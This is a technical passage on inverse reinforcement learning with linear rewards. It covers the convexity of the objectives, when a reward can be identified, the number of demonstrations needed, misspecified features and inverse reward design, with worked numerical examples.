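ln Σ exp(w·f(ξ)) = max over p of [Σ p(ξ) w·f(ξ) + H(p)],

where p ranges over all distributions over paths. For each p, the bracket is linear in w apart from the entropy, which does not depend on w, so the same proof applies. It also covers causal entropy, where the maximum runs over policies and the world may be random.

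Both methods therefore minimise the same kind of quantity, the best achievable value minus the value of the demonstrations. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, derive this form for the likelihood with any reward, linear or not. The expected log-likelihood is the expert's expected reward minus V(s₀), the value of the starting state with the entropy bonus included. V is convex whenever the reward is convex in its parameters. But the negative log-likelihood subtracts the expert's reward from V, so the proof also needs the reward to be concave, and only a linear function (plus a constant) is both convex and concave.

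| Method | What it optimises | Convex in | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's linear programs | Gap between the expert's action and the next best | Table of rewards, or weights | The analyst knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities |
| Abbeel and Ng, one max-margin step | Margin over the listed policies | Weights | The list stays fixed during the step |
| Abbeel and Ng, the whole search | Distance to μ_E | Feature expectations | Mixtures of policies are allowed, and planning is exact |
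| Linear programming (Syed and colleagues) | Learner's smallest advantage over the expert | Occupancy measure | The designer knows the transition probabilities and the signs of the weights |
| Maximum-margin planning | Hinge objective | Weights | Planning is exact, and the target path is fixed |
| Maximum entropy (2008) | Likelihood | Weights | Transitions are deterministic |
| Maximum causal entropy (2010) | Expert's reward minus V(s₀) | Weights | The analyst knows the transition probabilities, which may be random |

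Zhu and colleagues rewrote Ng and Russell's problem in CVXPY, a language for stating convex problems that standard software then solves.

Whether the causal-entropy problem is convex depends on the choice of unknowns. Gleave and Toyer note that it is not convex in general when the unknowns are the policy's action probabilities. The chance of reaching a junction is a product of earlier action probabilities, so the average features are not linear in those probabilities. With the occupancy measure as the unknown, the average features are linear and the entropy is concave, so the problem is convex. Gleave and Toyer solve for the weights rather than for either of these.

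### Two problems with one answer

With a linear reward, maximising entropy and maximising likelihood are dual problems, as Zeng and colleagues prove. Half of the argument takes one line. Let H(π) be the causal entropy of a policy π that matches the expert's features. Then for any weights w,

V(w) ≥ w·μ(π) + H(π) = w·μ_E + H(π), and therefore V(w) − w·μ_E ≥ H(π).

The inequality holds because V(w) is a maximum over all policies, and the equality requires the reward to be linear. The left side is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so for any weights it is at least the entropy of every policy that matches the features. The two sides are equal at the optimum, where the gradient is zero and the fitted policy matches the features.

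For the commuter, the only matching distribution has an entropy of 0.500. The weights (−1, −2, −0.5) give an average negative log-likelihood of 0.664, and the single update in the previous section lowers it to 0.577. An analyst can therefore tell that changing the weights further can lower it by at most 0.077, without knowing which weights would do so.

Zeng and colleagues use the duality to analyse a faster algorithm. Older methods solve a whole planning problem before each weight update, whereas theirs alternates one policy improvement step with one reward update. For a nonlinear reward, they prove that the algorithm comes within ε of a stationary point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The gradient is zero at a stationary point, but the fit may not be the best one. For a linear reward, they prove that the algorithm converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, though at a sublinear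 rate.

### Where convexity fails although the reward is linear

A linear reward is not enough if the rest of the objective breaks the pattern. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues restricted their claim of convexity to deterministic problems and called the likelihood for random transitions non-convex in a footnote. Consider again a driver choosing between a safe route and a level crossing. The only feature is time saved, which is 1 minute on the shortcut if the barrier is up and −4 minutes if it is down, with equal chances. The driver takes the safe route, and nobody records the barrier. The exact 2008 model averages over both possibilities:

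P(safe) = ½ · 1/(1 + exp(w)) + ½ · 1/(1 + exp(−4w)).

The negative log of this is close to 0.69 for very negative w, 0.98 at w = −1, 0.47 at w = 1, and close to 0.69 again for very large w. It rises, falls and rises again, so it is not convex. The approximation that Ziebart and colleagues adopted, which uses one Z for all outcomes, is convex, but it introduces the risk-seeking described in the previous section. Causal entropy avoids both the non-convexity and the risk-seeking.

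With a small data set, even the causal entropy problem may not be convex. Gleave and Toyer's derivation assumes that the next states in the demonstrations occur with their true probabilities, which is only roughly true of a finite sample. The sample's log-likelihood therefore contains an extra term, the difference between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state the expert actually reached. This term is a difference between convex functions, which need not be convex. Zeng and colleagues avoid it by basing their estimate on the simplified form, the expert's reward minus V(s₀).

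*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012; first appeared in 2007) minimises a different objective, the squared difference between the expert's action probabilities and those of the policy that the weights imply. This objective is not always convex. If an expert always picks A over B, and the model picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), the squared error in that probability is 1.00 at w = −10, 0.99 at w = −5 and 0.25 at w = 0. A convex function with the same values at −10 and 0 could be at most 0.63 at −5. The error is also almost constant between −10 and −5, so an algorithm that starts there has little indication of which way to move. The negative log-likelihood falls from 10 to 5 over the same range.

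Changing the target has a similar effect in maximum-margin planning. The remedy mentioned in an earlier section, accepting any path in a corridor around the expert's, replaces the expert's linear cost with a minimum over the corridor, which is concave. Suppose the corridor contains one path with two miles of grass and another with two miles of gravel, while a path outside it has one mile of each and a loss of 1. Costs of 3 per mile for grass and 1 for gravel fit perfectly, because the gravel path then costs less than the outside path by more than the required margin. By symmetry, costs of 1 and 3 also fit perfectly. Their average, 2 and 2, violates the margin by 1, so the objective has a ridge between two equally good explanations.

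Planners often spread the cost of an obstacle to neighbouring cells to allow for the robot's width. Ratliff and colleagues note that learning also stops being convex if the planner does this by taking the highest cost in a window. Averaging the costs instead keeps learning convex, because an average is linear.

An approximate planner leaves the objective convex but computes its value and slope wrongly. This causes trouble when the paths the search considers change with the weights. A fixed shortlist of paths keeps the problem convex, because the maximum over a shorter list is still a maximum of linear functions. Ziebart and colleagues could therefore limit the taxi model to reasonably good paths without losing convexity.

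### The best fit is not always the true reward

A global optimum fits the demonstrations as well as any weights can, but many different weights may fit equally well. Suppose another driver's choices follow the maximum-entropy model exactly, with weights (−1, −2, −0.5). An observer watches for years and learns the frequency of each route perfectly. Now add any multiple of (4, 7, 2) to the weights. The totals for the three routes are

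- A: 4 × 10 + 7 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 49
- B: 4 × 2 + 7 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 49
- C: 4 × 0 + 7 × 7 + 2 × 0 = 49

so the reward of every route changes by the same amount, and the predicted frequencies do not change at all. The objective is completely flat in this direction. Adding a quarter of (4, 7, 2) gives (0, −0.25, 0), a driver who cares about nothing but local miles. Route D, the new road, scores only 40 in this direction, so the weights stop agreeing when it opens.

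| Weights | A | B | C | D | Predicted share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: (−1, −2, −0.5) | −12.5 | −13.5 | −14 | −10.5 | 82% |
| Local miles only: (0, −0.25, 0) | −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.75 | −0.5 | 33% |
| Shortest: (0.10, −0.07, 0.05) | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.51 | 0.51 | 28% |

The last row has the smallest ‖w‖ of all the weights that fit, so a very small penalty on ‖w‖² would select it. The optimum would then be unique, but it would imply that the driver enjoys motorways and left turns. This does not matter on the old map, because all three rows match the driver's features and so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for each of them. Which row the algorithm returns affects only predictions for a new map. A few months of data with route D available would determine all three weights, including their size.

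The curvature of the maximum entropy objective in a direction u is the variance of u·f(ξ) across the paths the model predicts. The objective is therefore flat along u exactly when u·f(ξ) is the same for every path. Collinear features always create such a direction. If the designer added total miles as a fourth feature, raising its weight by 1 and lowering both mileage weights by 1 would leave the reward of every path unchanged on any map.

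Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies compare in a discounted problem that never ends, because every policy's value changes by the same amount. It does matter when trips differ in length, because a constant penalty per road segment counts more against routes with many segments. Ziebart and colleagues learned such a penalty for the Pittsburgh taxis, equivalent to 1.4 seconds per segment.

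A less obvious case is reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number chosen for each state. Along a path, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). For example, giving an agent a bonus for every step towards the office and taking it back for every step away would not change its best route.

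### What would identify the reward?

If the reward can be any function of state and action, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent with an entropy bonus whose policy π gives every action a positive probability. For any function v of the state, they prove that exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value:

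r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Behaviour determines the first term but not v, which has one free number per state. This is why, in Rawat and Rust's count, the unknown rewards outnumber the independent observations by exactly the number of states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to earlier work in economics by Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to pick one reward from the set that fits the behaviour, and proves how accurately a finite sample recovers it. This makes the estimate well defined, but the true reward may be a different member of the set.

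A short list of features removes much of this freedom. Shaping is a flat direction for a linear reward only if some weighted sum of the features equals γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This is always possible with one indicator for each state-action pair, but with 22 road features it would usually happen only by coincidence. The restriction helps only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

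Observing behavior under the same reward in a second environment also helps. A driver may turn onto the motorway because motorways are pleasant or because of where this one leads. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be recovered up to a constant from the policies of two agents who share it but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, provided these differ enough for a certain system of linear equations to have essentially one solution. If the system is close to having several solutions, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the recovered reward.

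*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) separates the rewards of whole paths from those of single steps. With deterministic transitions and one starting state, maximum-entropy behaviour always determines how much better one path is than another. Recovering the rewards of single steps requires solving a system of linear equations whose coefficients count how often each path visits each state-action pair. The solution is unique if the matrix of counts has full rank. The three routes are a small example of such a system, with feature totals in place of visit counts, and they supply two independent differences for three unknown weights.

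Random transitions can make it impossible to learn even the rewards of paths. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state is worth 10 more than the others, but the agent cannot influence whether it gets there. It therefore acts at random, just as it would if all states were equal, and no amount of data would distinguish the two cases.

Regular movement can also prevent a reward from being identified. An agent that must move one cell up, down, left or right at each step alternates between the black and white squares of a chessboard. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from every white one changes the discounted return of all paths from a given start by the same amount. Cao and colleagues use this kind of cycle to show that some rewards are unidentifiable. They also show that, if moves are deterministic,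 the horizon is finite and the final reward is known, this ambiguity disappears when the agent may stay in its starting cell and has at least one step more than it needs to reach any other cell. Abbeel and Ng's 64 block features also exclude the chessboard pattern, because they give every cell in a block the same reward.

### Units of measurement

Maximum-margin planning penalises large weights, so its results depend on the units of the features. Maximum entropy without such a penalty makes the same predictions whatever the units, because multiplying a feature by a constant divides its best weight by that constant.

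Neu and Szepesvári argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also assumes that the designer knows the right scale for each feature. A gap of ε in feature expectations causes a loss of at most ‖w‖ε, and the guarantee assumes that the absolute weights sum to at most 1. If the designer records delays in hours instead of seconds, the true weight on delay becomes 3,600 times larger. That assumption may then fail, and a gap that looks negligible can cause a large loss.

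One study tested several algorithms on 10-by-10 grids with five features and 1,000 recorded steps. It then multiplied the features by random matrices, which left the true reward linear in the new features.

| Algorithm | Mean error, original features | Mean error, transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's max-margin | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Policy matching, ordinary gradient | 0.001 | 0.026 |
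| Policy matching, natural gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The rise for max-margin is weak evidence on its own, because its errors on the original features had a standard deviation of 0.148. The error measure also favours policy matching, which minimises it. Even so, a non-convex method came closer to the expert's policy than a convex one, so the problem that is easier to optimise is not always more useful to solve.

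The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights, so the features' units don't matter. Ratliff and colleagues later found a similar correction for maximum-margin planning, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix of summed squares and products of the features along the expert's and the planner's paths. If a feature's values become ten times larger, the update to its weight becomes ten times smaller, and the costs change exactly as they would have in the old units. This version has no penalty on ‖w‖², which would make the result depend on the units again, and relies on stopping training early.

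## How many demonstrations does a linear reward need?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee compares the learner with μ_E, the expert's exact feature expectations, but in practice the learner has only an average over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With that many demonstrations, the learned policy has a value of at least the expert's minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Here k is the number of features, and the bound does not depend on the number of states.

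### Deriving the bound

Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that an average of m independent totals is far from its true mean:

P(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that at least one of the k averages is off by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m), even if the features aren't independent of one another.

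If every entry of the estimate is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, each squared error is at most ε²/(4k), so the k squared errors add up to at most ε²/4 and the whole vector is within ε/2. In rescaled units this means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting 2k exp(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives the theorem. The search then has to get within ε/2 of the estimate to keep the total error within ε.

No policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If we accept an error of 10% of that maximum and set δ = 0.05, the formula becomes 200k ln(40k). This requires about 19,000 trajectories for the 15 driving features, 100,000 for 64 features, and 44 million for one feature per cell of a 128-by-128 grid. Halving the accepted error quadruples each figure.

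The bound on the number of demonstrations doesn't involve the number of states, but only because the learner already knows the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch the case where the learner has to estimate them from the expert's trajectories, and there the bound grows with the cube of the number of states.

### What the experiments needed

Abbeel and Ng tested the data requirement on the 128-by-128 grid with 64 square blocks. An agent could try to move in four directions, and 30% of attempts produced a random move instead. Each block had a 90% chance of having no reward and otherwise got a random positive one. The expert was optimal, and γ was 0.99. The researchers varied the number of expert trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and compared their algorithm with three simpler ones:

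- "Mimic the expert" copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere.
- A stochastic policy chose actions in each block with the frequencies the expert had shown there.
- A majority-vote policy always took the expert's most common action in the block.

Their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when the researchers gave it only the features for blocks with nonzero rewards, about six or seven on average. The two block policies did better than mimicry at first but never reached the expert's level, because the best action can differ between cells in the same block.

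Mimicry has to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells, but each demonstration covers only a small part of the grid because, with γ = 0.99, roughly the first hundred steps of a trajectory carry most of the weight. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm only has to learn roughly which blocks the expert seeks out, and a planner computes the actions everywhere else. The planner was given the exact transition probabilities, which none of the baselines used. The researchers also scored the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, so the results assume that someone can identify that policy.

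In the driving simulator, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to imitate each style. The gap between that and 19,000 trajectories is enormous, though the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers judged the driving by eye, whereas the theorem guarantees a value within 10% for every admissible reward.

### Why the bound is loose

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable data possible, in which a feature's total is zero on half the trajectories and at its maximum on the rest. Real drivers vary less than that. If each feature's rescaled total stayed within a range of 0.1 instead of 1, the same argument would need a hundredth as many trajectories, about 190 for the driving features.

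The theorem also counts each trajectory as one observation, however long it is. The two-minute drive included many encounters with other cars, so averaging over the drive gives much more information than one independent draw.

The step from single entries to the whole vector also overstates how much data is needed, because it allows every feature to have its largest error at once. This cannot happen when the features are mutually exclusive. In the grid, the agent is in exactly one block at a time, so the rescaled totals are shares of (discounted) time that add up to 1. The squared length of such a vector is at most 1, so the expected squared distance between the average of m of them and the true mean is at most 1/m. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the distance exceeds 0.05 is at most 400/m. About 8,000 trajectories are therefore enough to keep that chance to 5%, whether there are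 64 blocks or 16,384 cells.

### When the number of features hardly matters

Syed and Schapire removed the factor k for features of any kind. If the absolute weights sum to at most 1, then |w·(μ − μ′)| is at most the largest gap in any one feature. Each entry of the estimate then only has to be accurate to within a fixed fraction of ε, and the √k in the proof disappears:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most ε/3.

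Abbeel and Ng made the same assumption about the weights, but they measured the error by its Euclidean length in their proof. Syed and Schapire believe that the smaller number also applies to the projection algorithm.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,100 | 9,100 |
| 15 | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 16,384 | 44 million | 24,000 |

These figures are again for an error of up to 10% of the maximum value and a 5% chance of failure. With fewer than nine features, the older bound is lower, because its factor of k is smaller than the ninefold increase in the newer bound from dividing ε by 3.

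Ziebart and colleagues note that the data needed for maximum entropy also grows logarithmically with the number of features. They assume bounded features, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each one, and combine the results with a union bound. They add that margin-based methods and action-by-action models rely on techniques that need data linear in the number of features. Their taxi model had 22 features and about 1,850 training trips. If the trips were independent, then with 95% confidence all 22 feature averages would differ from their true values by at most about 4% of the largest possible total for a trip.

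Since the averages are uncertain, the model can be required to match the average of feature i only to within a tolerance βᵢ. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's (2006) result that this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood with a penalty of βᵢ|wᵢ| on each weight. As in Ng and Russell's linear program, the penalty favours weights of zero, and it is stronger for features with less certain averages.

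The number of trajectories grows only logarithmically with the number of features if the weights stay within the assumed limit, but adding features can push them past it. Suppose every cell in a block of the grid has a reward of 0.5. One feature per block can represent this with a single weight of 0.5, while one feature per cell takes 256 weights of 0.5, which sum to 128. To satisfy the assumption, we have to divide the rewards by as much as 256, and the acceptable error shrinks with them. The number of trajectories then rises by a factor of 256², from 24,000 to about 1.6 billion. The Markov argument above gives a lower number, about 2 million, but that is still 256 times the number it gives for block features. A compact list of features therefore reduces the data needed when the reward is uniform within each block.

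### Getting more from each demonstration

Feature expectations record what the expert encountered but not which alternatives the expert rejected. This can be an advantage when the expert's actions aren't observed. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies learners given only the expert's feature vectors, as when a video shows how a car moves but not how the driver uses the controls.

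When the demonstrator's actions are available, they can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a probability distribution over weights and update it with each observed action, using the action-based model described earlier. They then estimate how much a policy could lose under the rewards that remain likely. On 9-by-9 grids with eight features, one demonstration gave a bound of 0.94 on the loss that was correct in 98% of trials. Syed and Schapire's method would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same bound. With one demonstration, its bound is 142.59, although no loss in these grids can exceed 10.

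In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration of collision-free driving with random lane changes to rank three policies. Their method gave the top rank to a safe policy that preferred the right lane and the bottom rank to one that deliberately hit cars. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe policy last, because its lane choices differed most from the demonstration.

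These bounds are lower partly because they guarantee less. They cover only rewards that are likely given the demonstrations, under an assumed level of noise in the expert's choices. When a fifth of the expert's actions were random and the researchers assumed a nearly perfect expert, the bounds often underestimated the true loss.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar bound to let a robot decide when it has enough demonstrations. In a 5-by-5 grid with four features, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each consisting of one state and the action to take there. They calculate that, for a loss threshold of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's theorem would require 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's would require 3,654,126. This comparison exaggerates the difference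 because the thresholds are not the same. The two large figures match the theorems' formulas with γ = 0.95 and an error of 0.1 in raw value, which is 0.5% of the maximum, while the robot's threshold was 10% of the gap between the best policy and a random one.

Trinh and colleagues also had 11 people teach the robot. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from them than in simulations with randomly chosen states, although some of their demonstrations were suboptimal. The researchers suggest that people pick more informative examples.

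### Recovering the reward is harder than matching the expert

All the bounds so far concern performance. Some theorists have instead tried to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that in the worst case estimating this set takes at least one observation of the expert per state, even when the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in known features.

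Their proof needs only one feature. An agent starts in one of S states, chooses between two actions, and stops. The feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and its weight w lies between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any w from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in exactly one state, only w = 0 is feasible, because a positive weight would make that choice a mistake and a negative weight would make all the others mistakes. An observer who has skipped even one state cannot tell which case holds.

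The same uncertainty hardly affects performance. If all starting states are equally likely, the two experts' feature expectations are 1 and 1 − 1/S. With S = 16,384 states, confusing the two experts changes the value by at most 0.006% of the maximum.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, score each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible value under it, instead of using the feasible set. For tasks with H steps and a linear reward with d features, they prove that (H³d/ε²) ln(1/δ) expert trajectories, up to constants and logarithms, are enough to estimate this shortfall to within ε for every reward with probability at least 1 − δ. For a reward table, the number of state-action pairs replaces d. The bound is linear in d rather than logarithmic because they allow weight vectors of length up to √d, which can be much larger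 than weights whose absolute values sum to 1.

The learner in this setting must also explore to learn the transition probabilities. Even with a linear reward, the amount of exploration it needs is independent of the number of states only if those probabilities are linear in the features too.

A reward can have a small shortfall and still be wrong. Lazzati and colleagues describe an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a soup at −1, and therefore always eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup has a shortfall of 0.01. So does a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup, which reverses the expert's ranking of the cake and the soup. More demonstrations of the expert eating the muffin would not help to separate these two rewards.

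An expert who sometimes chooses the cake reveals more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) analyse linear rewards with an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, and prove that its excess over the best achievable level shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier results gave 1/√n. Cutting the excess to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. The result holds even if no weights reproduce the expert exactly and the expert does not visit every state. It does not remove Theorem 2's ε², because the standard conversion from divergence to value takes a square root, which brings back 1/√n.

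Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no method can do much better when transitions are deterministic and some weights fit the expert exactly. They scale the error in each direction by the curvature of the objective, so errors in flat directions don't count. By that measure, (0, −0.25, 0) has zero error as an estimate of (−1, −2, −0.5), the true weights of the driver in the previous section, because both sets of weights give the same predictions on the old map.

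## What goes wrong when the chosen features cannot express the true reward?

The guarantees for matching feature expectations assume that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward. Misspecification means that no such weights exist, and it can occur with only two features.

Suppose that driving fast away from police earns 1, driving fast near police earns −10, and everything else earns 0. The designer supplies two features, "fast" and "near police", each either 0 or 1, and allows a constant term. The linear reward with the smallest worst-case error is 2.75 − 4.5 × fast − 5.5 × near police.

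| State | True reward | Best linear reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police | 0 | 2.75 | +2.75 |
| Fast, no police | 1 | −1.75 | −2.75 |
| Slow, near police | 0 | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| Fast, near police | −10 | −7.25 | +2.75 |

No other weights give a smaller maximum error. For any linear reward, the first row's reward minus the second and third rows' rewards plus the fourth's is 0, because the constant and both weights cancel. For the true reward, the result is 0 − 1 − 0 − 10 = −11. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 11, so at least one error is 11/4 = 2.75 or more.

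A linear reward gives speed the same value everywhere. Here that value is −4.5, so a planner using the best-fitting weights never drives fast, even on an empty road. If the weight on speed were positive, the planner would also drive fast past the police. Changing the weight on "near police" doesn't help, because it changes the reward for fast and slow driving equally.

Adding a third feature, the product of the other two, fixes this. The product is 1 only when the car is both fast and near police. With weights of 1 on "fast", 0 on "near police" and −11 on the product, the reward matches the true reward in all four states. It is still linear in the weights, so the earlier algorithms work. But somebody has to think of which products to add, and the 22 features in the Pittsburgh taxi study form 231 pairs and 1,540 triples. Later methods search for useful combinations automatically.

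### How much performance a misfit costs

Suppose police are nearby 20% of the time, whatever the driver does, and the expert drives fast except when they are. The expert's feature averages are 0.8 for "fast" and 0.2 for "near police", and its average reward is 0.8 per step. A learner can match both feature averages by driving fast whenever police are nearby and three quarters of the rest of the time. It gains 0.6 per step away from police but loses 2 near them, for an average reward of −1.4. A maximum entropy learner matches the averages by driving fast 80% of the time whether or not police are nearby, and its average reward is −0.96.

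There is a limit to this damage. Write the true reward as R(s) = w·f(s) + r(s), where the residual r(s) is never larger than e in absolute value. The value of a policy is then

w·μ(π) + E[r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + … | π].

Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the second term lies between −e/(1 − γ) and e/(1 − γ). It can therefore differ between two policies by at most twice that amount, which gives

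loss compared with the expert ≤ |w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| + 2e/(1 − γ).

Feature matching controls only the first term. Abbeel and Ng describe the result as a graceful degradation of performance, with a loss proportional to the largest residual, but they do not give the constant.

The police example can reach this bound. If police are nearby half the time, a learner that does the exact opposite of the expert still matches the expert on both features. The expert earns 0.5 per step and the learner earns −5, so the gap is 5.5, or twice 2.75.

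Nothing guarantees that e is small. It depends on the features, and the designer can't calculate it without knowing the true reward. Because e is a maximum over states, an error in a rare state counts as much as one in a common state. If police are nearby 1% of the time, a weight of 1 on speed and 0 on police gives the right reward the rest of the time, but is wrong by 11 when the car speeds past a patrol. A designer who checked only typical driving would probably not notice the error.

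The bound also compares the learner with the expert in the same environment. On a road without police, the two original features express the reward perfectly, so e = 0 and a learner that matches the expert loses nothing. If the designer then uses the learned reward in a city with police, e is at least 2.75. The learner has no expert in the city whose features it could match, so the planner has to rely on the learned weights.

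### A feature the learner cannot see

A learner may also lack a basic feature. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, assume that the true reward is w·f(s), with w of length 1, but that the learner observes only Af(s). The matrix A might delete some of the features or mix them together. They define the teaching risk as

ρ = the maximum of w·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

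Here v is a change in features that the learner cannot detect, and w·v is its effect on the reward. If A only deletes features, ρ is the length of the deleted part of w. For the commuter, whose weights (−1, −2, −0.5) are rescaled to length 1, leaving out left turns gives a risk of 0.22, and leaving out local miles gives 0.87.

Suppose the learner matches the expert to within ε in the features it can see. Haug and colleagues prove that its true value then differs from the expert's by less than

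ε/σ + ρD,

where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales the differences it can detect (1 if A only deletes features). The proof splits the gap between expert and learner into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is at most ε/σ long. The invisible part is at most D long, and each unit of it changes the value by at most ρ. More demonstrations can shrink ε, but they leave ρD unchanged.

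In the paper's simplest example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. The expert walks to the right-hand end and alternates between the two best cells. A learner that walks to the left-hand end and alternates between the two worst cells matches the expert in the one feature it sees. The middle cell has zero weight in the true reward, so the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value.

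A worse demonstration would be safer here. If the teacher goes to the middle cell and then alternates between it and the cell on its right, the worst deterministic policy that matches the demonstration's feature values alternates between the middle cell and the cell on its left. That policy is bad, but much better than staying at the left-hand end.

Haug and colleagues also prove that any positive teaching risk makes the truly optimal policy suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the possible feature expectations form a region with a smooth boundary. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the region has corners, and a policy at a corner can stay optimal when the weights change. For example, Route A is the commuter's best route under both the true weights and the weights (−1, −3, 0), which an observer who ignores left turns could find.

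The experiments tested the bound on 20-by-20 grids with 100 block features, giving learners random matrices A with 1 to 100 rows. The learners' performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower. Many learners did well despite a high risk, so the bound is pessimistic. When the teacher could reveal features one at a time, choosing the feature that reduced the risk most worked much better than choosing at random. It worked only slightly worse than simulating the learner's response to every candidate feature, which takes far longer. Both the risk-based method and the simulation require the teacher to know the true weights.

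### Features that agree only in training

Even a complete list of features can mislead if the training environment never separates them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, study this problem with a designer who writes down a reward instead of demonstrating behaviour. The designer tests the written reward, called the proxy, in a training environment. The robot treats it as evidence about the true reward and assumes that

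P(proxy | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃),

where μ̃ is the feature expectations of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β measures the designer's competence. Designers are therefore more likely to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. One of the paper's approximations treats the proxy as β demonstrations with features μ̃ and applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so the same ambiguities arise with real demonstrations.

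The experiments use Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and targets. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map has no lava, but 5% of the test map is lava. The weight on lava doesn't affect behavior in training, so the proxy reward contains no information about what that weight should be.

In another version, two sensors each report whether a cell is grass, dirt or a target, and their reports always match in training. If a target is worth 1, the weights on the two target indicators could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2, and all fit the training map equally well. On the test map, one sensor reports lava as grass and the other reports it as a target, so the three sets of weights give lava different rewards.

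Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample many sets of weights from the distribution and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. In their experiments, a robot that planned this way entered lava less often than one that maximized the proxy reward directly, and it preferred targets on which both sensors agreed. It also avoided lava when it had no lava indicator and the proxy was a linear function of 50 raw measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the proxy instead used the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

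Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to a feature can change which path has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which path has the highest expected reward. If the designer shifts the features so that they are all zero for one path, that path scores 0 under every set of weights, and another path is chosen over it only if it scores above 0 under all of them. Measuring features relative to their averages in training worked best. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold.

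Uncertainty about the weights doesn't make up for a missing feature such as the product of speed and "near police". Suppose a robot learns on a road without police that speed is good. In the city, it is unsure about the weight on "near police" and may take a detour to avoid patrols. If it can't avoid one, it drives past fast, because every set of weights it considers likely rewards speed near police too.

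### Demonstrations that no cost explains

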